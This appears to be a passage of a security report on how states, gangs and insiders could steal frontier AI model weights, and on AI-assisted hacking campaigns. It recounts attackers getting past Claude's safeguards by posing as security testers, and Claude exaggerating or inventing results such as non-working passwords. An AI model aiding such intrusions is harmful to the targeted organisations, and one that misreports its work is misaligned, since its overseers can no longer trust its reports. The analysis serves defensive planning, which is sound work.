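North Korea would probably want money from an AI company too. In 2024 one of its hacking groups stole proprietary information from an American aerospace company and demanded 100 bitcoin for its return. North Korean hackers also tried to sell stolen data, including some from NASA, to a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, according to MSMT. North Korea might demand a ransom for stolen model weights, whereas most states would try to keep the theft quiet. It would also value a model that helps its hackers rob cryptocurrency exchanges, and running a model for that purpose takes few chips.

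Using the weights on a larger scale would be difficult even with the stolen money. TRM estimates that the Binance attacker still holds $2.4 billion that no issuer can freeze. At $300,000 a server, this would buy 8,000 servers with 64,000 chips. They would draw about 80 megawatts before cooling, and no legitimate supplier could sell them to North Korea. The best argument against an attack on an AI developer may be that robbing another exchange would bring in more money for the same effort.

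### How the remote IT worker scheme works

North Koreans also get inside companies by taking jobs under false names. Several governments described the scheme in a joint warning of July 2026, IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). A typical case has five steps:

1. **False identity.** The worker forges identity documents or uses those of a real person, who may help in return for a fee.
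2. **Hiring.** The worker applies for a remote job. The FBI (2025) warns that contract work is a common way in. A stand-in may attend the interview, or the worker may use AI to get through it. The security company Nisos infiltrated a group that did this, according to Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*.
3. **Laptop host.** The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, for example. A helper there keeps it running, often beside many others in a "laptop farm", and the worker controls it from abroad. To the employer, the worker seems to be in the right country.
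4. **Salary.** The employer pays a third party's bank account. The account's owner keeps a share and forwards the rest, which eventually reaches a North Korean agency.
5. **Access.** The worker can now open the files and systems that the job requires. Some just do the work, while others copy data or steal cryptocurrency.

North Korean IT workers typically earn between $3,500 and $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) counted 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China, where most are based. The combined income of those in China would be between $42 million and $180 million a year, about 3 to 12 percent of what the Bybit theft brought in. The main danger to an AI company is the access these workers get to its systems.

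However, 38 North warns against treating every North Korean IT worker as a trained hacker. In 2024, suspected IT workers stole $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, and then struggled to move the money. Good work isn't evidence of innocence. According to Realtid's *Presterade bäst på bolaget*, a Swedish news report, when a Google analyst told one company that an employee was a North Korean operative, the company asked if the analyst was certain, because the employee was one of its best.

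Realtid also reports that AI and machine-learning jobs have been particular targets. According to PC Gamer, Chainalysis has described a newer version of the scheme in which people posing as investors use meetings and requests for information to learn about a company's systems. No frontier AI developer appears to have said publicly that it hired a North Korean worker.

The scheme casts some doubt on RAND's 2024 scores. The experts gave OC3 attackers only 1 out of 5 for getting a trained agent hired, yet one fake worker costs far less than OC3's $1 million limit. The score may still be reasonable, because most of these jobs don't bring the worker close to model weights. But a developer that hires remotely shouldn't wait until SL4 to verify applicants' identities.

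### Iran

Iran's two main hacking organisations are the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the military, and the Ministry of Intelligence. Both spy on dissidents and foreign officials, mostly through phishing. Their intrusions are usually less sophisticated than Russia's best, but the two organisations are more willing to destroy things.

In 2012, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. In March 2026, Handala, a group that researchers tie to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed a similar attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company. The attackers reportedly erased devices through Stryker's own management software, so they needed an administrator's account more than advanced malware.

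The conflict with the United States has shifted Iran's operations from espionage towards disruption and destruction, according to CoinGeek's account of CrowdStrike's research. Claims Journal reports that Russian and Iranian groups have sometimes used destructive malware against technology companies. In April 2026 the FBI and other American agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting industrial controllers across critical infrastructure. Data centres use similar controllers for power and cooling.

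Iran can also attack data centres directly. In March 2026 its drones struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain.

Iran has few advanced chips, so it would gain little from stolen weights beyond help for its hackers and analysts. But it could hurt an American developer by publishing the weights. US prosecutors say that hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard stole files from Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and tried to pass them to the press.

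### Friendly governments that spied on companies

The best-documented case involves Google. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private links between Google's data centres outside the United States. Google had treated those links as part of its own network and had not yet encrypted all of them, but it hurried to finish after the disclosure. An attacker who tapped a developer's internal links today might be able to copy model weights as they moved between data centres if the traffic was unencrypted.

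GCHQ also broke into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, according to other Snowden documents. It redirected the company's engineers to fake versions of websites they used, such as LinkedIn, and infected their computers. Britain and Belgium were NATO allies and members of the European Union. GCHQ appears to have wanted access to the communications Belgacom carried, not the company's trade secrets.

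France and Israel have faced accusations of stealing technology itself:

- **France:** In the late 1980s, French intelligence placed agents in the European offices of IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning, according to press reports. They reportedly passed secrets to a French computer maker. Pierre Marion, a former head of the French foreign intelligence service, openly defended spying on American companies.
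- **Israel:** In 1986 Recon/Optical, an Illinois maker of spy cameras, caught Israeli air force officers leaving its plant with technical documents. Israel later paid the company damages.

These two cases are about 40 years old and are weak evidence of what either government would do now. France and Israel both have capable hackers and growing AI industries, so they could use stolen insights, and France could run stolen weights at a useful scale. Neither is publicly known to have run an operation against a frontier AI company. An ally also has more to lose from exposure, because it depends on the United States for weapons, intelligence and chips.

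### Gulf states that host data centres

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building large AI data centres with American partners. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 was to build. A host government has easier access to a data centre than other governments do, because it controls visas, customs and the power supply, and its police can enter the building.

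The Emirati and Saudi governments have both targeted individuals through technology. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the iPhones of activists and foreign officials. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said he had taken bribes for information about critics of the Saudi government.

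There is no public evidence that either government has tried to steal model weights or plans to. Their known targets were mostly critics and political rivals. They have strong reasons not to steal from AI companies, since the United States could stop supplying chips. But a developer that stores weights in a data centre in either country depends on those reasons lasting as long as the data centre does. It can reduce this dependence by keeping its most valuable unreleased models elsewhere.

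### The developer's own government

A developer's own government can get access covertly, without the developer's knowledge. Encryption, monitoring and staff checks may help against this. The government can also legally order the company to cooperate, sometimes in secret. Good security then offers little protection, because the company itself provides the access. The company's main defence is to challenge the order in court.

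RAND warns that developers will have a "significantly harder time" securing their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power to carry out domestic cyber or physical operations. It doesn't name any of these countries. Securing weights there is harder because a domestic agency can send officers to a developer's office without crossing a border, and the local police will not arrest them.

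The Google case shows that a government may use both legal and covert access. The NSA already had a legal process for getting data on particular users from Google, but it also tapped the company's links. The taps were abroad, where American law placed fewer restrictions on the NSA, so the case doesn't prove the agency would do the same inside the United States.

Legal orders can also come from a friendly country where a company does business. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users.

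In 2026, the US government openly pressured Anthropic to let the Defense Department use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. He then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

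Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, and there is no public evidence that officials tried to take the weights. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to hand them over. Still, the threat makes legal compulsion a real concern. For an American developer, it is probably also more likely than covert theft, because the government can threaten the company openly and so has less need to steal the weights.

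A developer can't design its security to defeat lawful orders, and it needs its government's help against foreign spies. But the developer can require several people to approve any copying of the weights, and it can keep records that no single employee can erase. These measures would make it harder for an agency to get a copy through one cooperative employee, and they also work against ordinary insiders.

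### How the governments compare

The capability tiers below are rough judgements from the public record, and RAND has not assigned them to these countries.

| Government | Capability | Likely aim | Ability to exploit stolen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | OC4 routinely, OC5 for a few targets | Spying, access to customers, sabotage in a crisis | Small-scale use; few advanced chips |
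| North Korea | Up to OC4, with a strong record of taking over employees' access | Money and better hacking tools | Small-scale use; ransom or sale |
| Iran | Mostly OC3, some OC4 | Disruption, retaliation, spying on opponents | Very small-scale use; could publish the weights |
| Britain, France and Israel | At least OC4; OC5 for Britain | Intelligence; help for domestic industry in the older French and Israeli cases | Moderate, but exposure would be costly |
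| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Bought tools, plus control over local sites | No public evidence of a plan to steal weights | Potentially high, while American chip supplies last |
| United States, towards its own developers | OC5, plus legal powers | Use of models on its own terms | Very high |

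## When do attackers use people and physical access?

A state can hack a foreign company from home with little risk of arrest, so it needs a good reason to send people instead. One such reason is that the target is offline. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, had to reach machines with no internet connection. RAND cites a news report that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with an infected USB device.

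A secret may also exist only in someone's head, so hacking can't obtain it. In other cases, attackers may have tried remote hacking and failed. When US prosecutors charged seven officers of Russia's GRU in October 2018, they said the agency sent teams abroad if its hackers couldn't steal a login remotely, or if the stolen login didn't give enough access.

Recruiting an insider can also be much cheaper than buying an exploit. A Saudi official gave a Twitter employee $242,000 in cash and gifts for private user data. Crowdfense, an exploit broker, offers at least $5 million for one zero-click iPhone exploit chain, more than 20 times as much.

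### Bribery at Twitter and Tesla

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven ways attackers can use people to get a company's secrets: bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, pressure through an organisation, casual questioning and former employees. Bribery is among the ways best supported by evidence from court cases.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014, a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a watch, which Abouammo later advertised for $42,000. After the meeting, Abouammo began looking up private information about several Twitter accounts, including one belonging to a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, the official sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in Abouammo's father's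 name, and another $100,000, with an apology for the delay, shortly after Abouammo left Twitter.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. His convictions for fraud and for acting as a foreign agent stand (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

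Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of accessing thousands of accounts for Saudi Arabia. He left the country before they charged him, according to Middle East Eye, so no jury has ruled on the accusation. Prosecutors said neither man's job required access to users' private data. A spy may find it easier to recruit an obscure employee with too much access than a famous researcher.

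In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen working with a criminal gang, visited a Russian-speaking employee of Tesla's Nevada factory and offered him $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to put malware on the company's network. The gang planned to distract Tesla's security staff with junk traffic while the malware copied data, and then to demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and he secretly recorded later meetings. Agents arrested Kriuchkov that August. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to time served, about nine months.

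Prosecutors did not accuse the Russian government of involvement. The offer equalled the entire budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation, but the gang could have paid it out of the ransom. An attacker's budget is therefore a poor guide to how large a bribe it can promise.

### The paid talk at GE Aviation

Casual questioning works best on people who don't realise they are talking to a spy. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used aliases, front companies and universities to invite aviation experts to China, often to give a talk. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes his attempt to get the design of a GE Aviation fan module that no other company had managed to copy.

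In March 2017 a GE engineer in Cincinnati received an invitation to speak at a Chinese university. He went in May, met Xu, and accepted travel expenses and a fee. The FBI then took over the engineer's side of the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for information on specifications and the design process, and the FBI, with GE's help, sent him two pages marked proprietary. In February Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April, when he arrived for a meeting carrying cash and photographs of the engineer.

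Each request was only a little more suspicious than the last. While other officers took Xu's guests to dinner, he and his colleagues hacked or copied the guests' computers in hotel rooms, so he didn't need the guests to talk. He also recruited insiders at a French engine maker's site in China, and one of them planted malware on a visiting colleague's computer.

An appeals court later upheld Xu's conviction and 20-year sentence, according to the US Department of Justice. He served less than seven years before President Biden cut the sentence short in November 2024, citing the national interest (US Department of Justice, *Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2024). The decision helped to free three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. A state that can trade prisoners can take more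 risks with its officers than a gang can with its members.

### Why recruiters lie about who they are

RAND points out that spies can invent whatever employer and cause will appeal to the target, so they don't have to ask an employee to betray the company to a foreign power. An AI researcher who thinks progress is too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down. Another might accept money to "test" a product without seeing the payment as a bribe.

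A simple model shows how much a good cover story can help. Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time. Each agrees with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, or refuses and says nothing. One report ends the operation. If the recruiter can keep trying, the chance of finding a recruit before anyone reports is:

a / (a + r)

If an attacker approaches employees one at a time, and 2 percent would accept an open bribe while 30 percent would report it, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is about 6 percent. If a cover story raises acceptance to 5 percent and lowers reporting to 3 percent, the chance is about 63 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a company benefits when staff report odd approaches they have turned down.

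### Threats, romance, planted staff and business deals

A recruiter can extort an employee by first asking them to copy one apparently harmless file as a favour, then threatening to expose the copying unless they copy more. States can also threaten an employee's relatives. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

Seduction is harder to document because a real relationship can look the same from the outside. Benjamin Bishop, a US defence contractor in Hawaii, went to prison in 2014 for giving secrets to a Chinese student he had met at a military conference and begun dating. The FBI suspected that she had attended the conference to find people like him, but nobody publicly proved that she worked for China.

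Xu also used a planted candidate, Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago. In January 2014 he registered Ji as an overseas agent and had him collect background information on at least nine possible recruits. Ji joined the US Army in 2016 and planned to get citizenship and a top-secret clearance. This plan took years of preparation, whereas North Korea's fake IT workers can get ordinary remote jobs much faster.

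An attacker can also pressure a whole company, for example by investing in it and then pushing it into a partnership that gives outsiders access. RAND cites American allegations that Huawei used legitimate business to steal trade secrets, though this example is more about access than pressure. In one incident, a Huawei engineer working in a T-Mobile laboratory carried off part of a phone-testing robot in his bag. A jury awarded T-Mobile $4.8 million in 2017.

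Former employees may not need to steal anything, because they remember how things work. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, later joined its rival Samsung. TSMC accused him of passing on its secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

### Getting close to the equipment

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers outside a hotel in The Hague, next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Their rented car had equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The Dutch expelled the four men and published the evidence that October, but Russia called the visit routine. One of the men's laptops had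 also been used in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, so this was probably not the team's first trip.

Attackers no longer always have to travel to get physically close to a target. In 2022, according to the security company Volexity, a hacking group linked to the GRU broke into an organisation across the street from its target in Washington and used a computer there to join the target's Wi-Fi. The group used the Wi-Fi because it required only a valid password, which they already had, while the target's internet services also required a second proof of identity.

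A state can also tamper with equipment before it arrives, as Soviet intelligence did with the American embassy's typewriters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's state telecoms company, planted malware in them and sent them on, which gave the agency access to the Syrian mobile network. In another case, made public in 2015, people who had attended a scientific conference in Houston received a CD of the proceedings that contained malware.

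Devices also leak signals, such as radio waves, sound and changes in power use, that can reveal what they are processing. RAND reports that the CIA once used microphones in the office below Egypt's embassy to pick up signals from an Egyptian cipher machine. Such attacks used to require an intelligence agency, but researchers have since used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. However, an experiment is easier than an operation in a busy building because the researchers choose the device and know what to look for.

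Disconnecting a network from the internet doesn't fully protect it, because it can be reconnected by accident. An expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks had detected unintended connections about 300 times a year. A patient attacker could wait for such a connection instead of sending a spy.

### Why weights and insights leave by different routes

A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the hard part of carrying out the weights is reaching a server that can read them and copying from it for long enough. At 100 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take about five and a half hours. Copying directly to a drive would avoid the jump in network traffic that might expose a remote thief.

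Slow routes such as leaking signals separate the two assets more clearly. Suppose a spy can extract 1,000 bytes a second:

| What the spy wants | Approximate size | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a second |
| A 500-word explanation of an insight | 3,000 bytes | 3 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 33 minutes |
| The weights of a large model | 2 terabytes | 63 years |

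Nobody would steal the weights themselves this way, but a spy might steal the key that decrypts them and then copy the weights by another route. A person who helps steal weights therefore usually plays one part in a larger operation that still needs hackers or someone with access to the servers.

An attacker who wants an insight may need only one talkative employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that knowing what doesn't work is also valuable. A competitor who hears that a rival dropped a method after six months of work saves that time without seeing any code. But some insights are too long to pass on in conversation. An employee can't recite 50,000 lines of code, so a thief who wants a whole training system still needs the files.

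### Which attackers can use each route

These are rough judgements based on public cases and RAND's work. They give the weakest attacker who could plausibly use each route.

| Route | Weakest plausible attacker | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual questioning, reading a screen over someone's shoulder | OC1 | Knowing what to ask or look for |
| Learning from former employees | OC1 | Finding one who will talk |
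| Leaving an infected USB device for staff to find | OC2 | Staff or computers that reject unknown devices |
| Bribery and extortion | OC3 | Employees who report the approach |
| Long-term seduction | OC3, more often a state | Time and a convincing agent |
| Planting someone in a sensitive job | OC4 | Years of preparation |
| Pressure through investment or partnerships | OC4 | Money and a believable business |
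| Tampering with equipment in transit | OC4 | Access to shipping or customs |
| Reading signals from a guarded building | OC4 | Getting close with the right equipment |

The evidence for the cheapest routes is good but not perfect. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers saw sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. However, 3M, which sells privacy screens, sponsored the study.

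Some attack routes may also require less capability than RAND's 2024 scores suggest. RAND rated an armed break-in as infeasible for attackers below OC4, yet its own example is a gang that overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. Getting in didn't require a state's resources. The thieves probably wanted the hardware, though, and finding the right server and decrypting its contents would have been much harder.

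### What is known about AI companies

There is little public evidence that spies have used these methods against frontier AI developers. No developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign intelligence officer bribed, blackmailed or seduced one of its employees, or planted an agent on its staff. Some of the most dramatic claims are close to rumour. For example, The Times of London reported in October 2025 that Chinese and Russian women were seducing technology workers in Silicon Valley, but it relied heavily on the accounts of consultants and former officials.

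Court cases are better evidence of how spies work than of how often they succeed. The approaches to Tesla and GE Aviation and the OPCW operation all failed, but a successful operation may never reach a court.

Small companies may also be slow to notice. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that some of the smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". In the same article, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, expected espionage against AI over the next five years to resemble espionage against the chip industry over the previous five. About half of that time has passed, and the best-documented case is still Linwei Ding's at Google. The judge in that case threw out the espionage convictions.

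## Does AI let weaker attackers do what only stronger ones could?

RAND defines its tiers largely by how many skilled people work on an operation and for how long. If AI can do skilled work, a small group could run an operation that used to need a large one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals.

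An OC3 operation's ten professionals, each working 160 hours a month, would work 6,400 hours in four months. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in one real campaign. If AI did the same share here, people would have 640 to 1,280 hours of work left, which two people could finish in two to four months.

The calculation assumes that two people can supervise what ten used to do, and it counts only hacking. OC4 and OC5 operations also depend on things that aren't hacking labour. These are rough judgements:

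| Input | Who has it without AI | What AI can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching systems for weaknesses | Everyone, slowly | Most of the work, on many targets at once |
| Finding individual zero-days | Mostly OC3 and above | Many candidates, which someone must check |
| Rebuilding malware that defenders have detected | OC3 and above | Most of the work |
| Tricking employees | Everyone | Better messages, faked voices and video |
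| Bribed or planted insiders | OC3 for bribes, OC4 for planted agents | Help choosing whom to approach |
| Physical access to guarded sites | Mostly OC4 and above | Very little |
| Interception through a state's networks | OC4 and above | Faster sorting of what the state collects |
| Legal cover for the hackers | OC4 and above | Nothing |

AI can help a criminal gang break in the way states often do, by guessing passwords or exploiting old software flaws. But even excellent AI doesn't give a gang all the capabilities of an intelligence service.

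### GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to attacking. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, one to four hours of work by Claude required two to ten minutes of a person's time. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

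Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that the hackers broke into as many as four of their targets, or about 13 percent. Nobody knows how many the same group would have broken into by hand. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

Anthropic named no victims and published no technical evidence that other companies could use to check its account. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers as Chinese-backed. No independent agency had confirmed the attribution at the time, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack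 targeting global organizations* (2025).

These doubts are mostly about who was behind the campaign. Anthropic's account of the automation is more reliable than its attribution, because it could see what Claude did. But if the attribution is right, the case shows a well-resourced state group saving labour rather than a weak attacker matching a stronger one. The best reason to expect weaker attackers to do the same is that the group relied mostly on free, open-source hacking tools.

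### What Anthropic found in 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had seen this way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. Its cases from the previous nine months included:

- **A Russian espionage operator**, consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, who targeted more than 20 organisations. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware, then rebuilt it until they no longer did.
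- **Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters**, who took over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- **Two Chinese undergraduates**, whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026).
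- **A lone hacktivist**, who attacked European political parties using stolen access to AI models.

The undergraduates' case is the clearest challenge to RAND's 2024 scores, which gave OC2 attackers only a 20 to 40 percent chance of success with individual zero-days. But the flaws were only described as "possible", and a suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless or impossible to exploit. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical attacker can do.

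*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent of the users sought help developing tools such as malware. Only 6.5 percent used AI for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Lateral movement is much of what a thief would have to do to get from an employee's laptop to the model weights.

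Guru and colleagues scored each user's risk from the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the real or potential harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. These results support the idea that skill matters less than it did. However, the scores don't measure whether attacks succeeded, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

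### ARTEX

ARTEX, the open-source program that hackers used against ConnectWise's customers, is a harness for AI models. It gives a model hacking tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides the attack among several agents. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests and withdrew it in October because of abuse, but copies still circulate.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks by a China-linked group that ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's models. The group used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations, including American semiconductor companies, in 11 days. A person working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, but with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

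The AI was probably cheap to use. In one intrusion, the planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $420 at an illustrative $0.30 per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5 per million. Even the higher figure is within RAND's $10,000 limit for OC2, but neither figure includes the model's output or the other agents.

Success rates are much less certain:

| Campaign | Organisations or accounts targeted | Known successes |
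| --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | Up to 4 (13%) |
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 (7%) |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | 9 confirmed (under 5%), or about 140 with probable cases |

The ConnectWise figures come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), which attributes the victim count to the security company Huntress. Both Vapor Panda figures come from CrowdStrike, which confirmed activity inside nine organisations in its written account. The figure of 140 it gave CyberScoop includes intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence.

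Less powerful attackers use ARTEX too. CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably behind attacks on South Korean financial institutions, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The attacker took personal data on about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, although we can't tell from either Korean case how skilled the attackers were.

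### The breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers had probably used AI in recent breaches of American government systems. Officials were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The Times linked the AI tool ARTEX to suspected intrusions at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department.

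Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that, according to an American official, the CIA-related breach involved no classified information. It also reports that the FBI's alert about ARTEX did not mention the agency breaches or blame China for them. China denied involvement. The extent of the damage is still unclear, so these breaches are better evidence that AI-assisted hackers can reach important institutions than that they can steal well-guarded secrets.

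ARTEX reportedly tries large numbers of known flaws that its victims haven't fixed. CISA warned on 30 November that such programs "do not change" attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, only the speed and scale of attacks (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a warning about AI and cyberattacks in 2026. Official warnings are good evidence of what worries governments, but they rarely include enough detail to show which attackers have gained most.

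Current AI attacks also trade stealth for speed, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). This suits a criminal who can copy a customer database in an hour. It would be less useful to a thief who has to stay hidden for months to reach model weights, though the Russian operator's self-repairing malware suggests that AI can also help with stealth.

### What controlled tests show

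Reports of real attacks leave out most failures, so it is useful to check them against tests in which researchers know the target and count every attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for such tests. In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

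In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But AISI's ranges had no staff defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

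AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos then exceeded that trend. A doubling time based on a few years of models can change quickly.

The OC3 operation estimated above takes 6,400 hours, 320 times as long as the 20-hour exercise, so an AI that can finish the range cannot necessarily replace the whole team. Closing that gap would take a little over eight doublings, or about three years and three months at 4.7 months each. This is a poor forecast of when AI could run such an operation, because attackers can split the work into short tasks and have a person connect them, as GTG-1002 did.

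### Who gains most?

Weaker attackers may gain more in proportion because hacking makes up more of their work. Suppose AI lets each hacker do the work of five. An OC3 team of ten then needs only two people. Suppose also that an OC4 team of 100 has 60 hackers and 40 spies, physical specialists and other staff whom AI can't replace. It still needs 52 people:

60 ÷ 5 + 40 = 52

A state with 10,000 staff could therefore run about 192 OC4 operations a year instead of 100. The gang's team shrinks by 80 percent and the state's by only 48 percent, but the gang still can't run OC4 operations. A defender who worries mainly about OC4 should be more concerned about the state's roughly 92 extra operations than about the gang's smaller team.

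Strong attackers also have better material to give an AI. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body, its operator gave ARTEX login keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory and another key from a 2024 leak, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). An amateur could have downloaded the same program but might not have had the keys. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group that had gained the ability to attack hundreds of organisations at once.

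Defenders might gain more than either weaker or stronger attackers. They can read their own source code, test their systems without hiding and fix a flaw permanently. AI attackers that try everything are also likely to trigger decoys. But defenders still have to fix the flaws they find, and they can be slow to respond to attacks. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert may take seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. Microsoft found that some attackers using ARTEX gained high-level cloud access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

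Roth also argues that obscurity no longer protects systems. Skilled hackers used to save their attention for valuable targets, but AI agents can also examine a forgotten website or an old supplier portal. A frontier developer with strong AI models and a large security team may be able to keep up, but its smaller suppliers may not. TeamPCP's attacks showed how much damage can spread from such suppliers.

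Public evidence suggests that AI has helped weaker attackers most with fast attacks on many poorly defended targets. States have gained the same speed and kept their other advantages. No public case shows a small group using AI to complete a long, covert operation against a company with strong security. Whether defenders gain an advantage over attackers probably depends more on how quickly they can fix their systems than on how good their AI models are.

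### Restricted models and open-weight models

Developers can keep their most capable models away from attackers, at least for a while. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, although it found plenty with weaker ones. This suggests that restrictions and safeguards helped, but Anthropic can only report misuse it has noticed.

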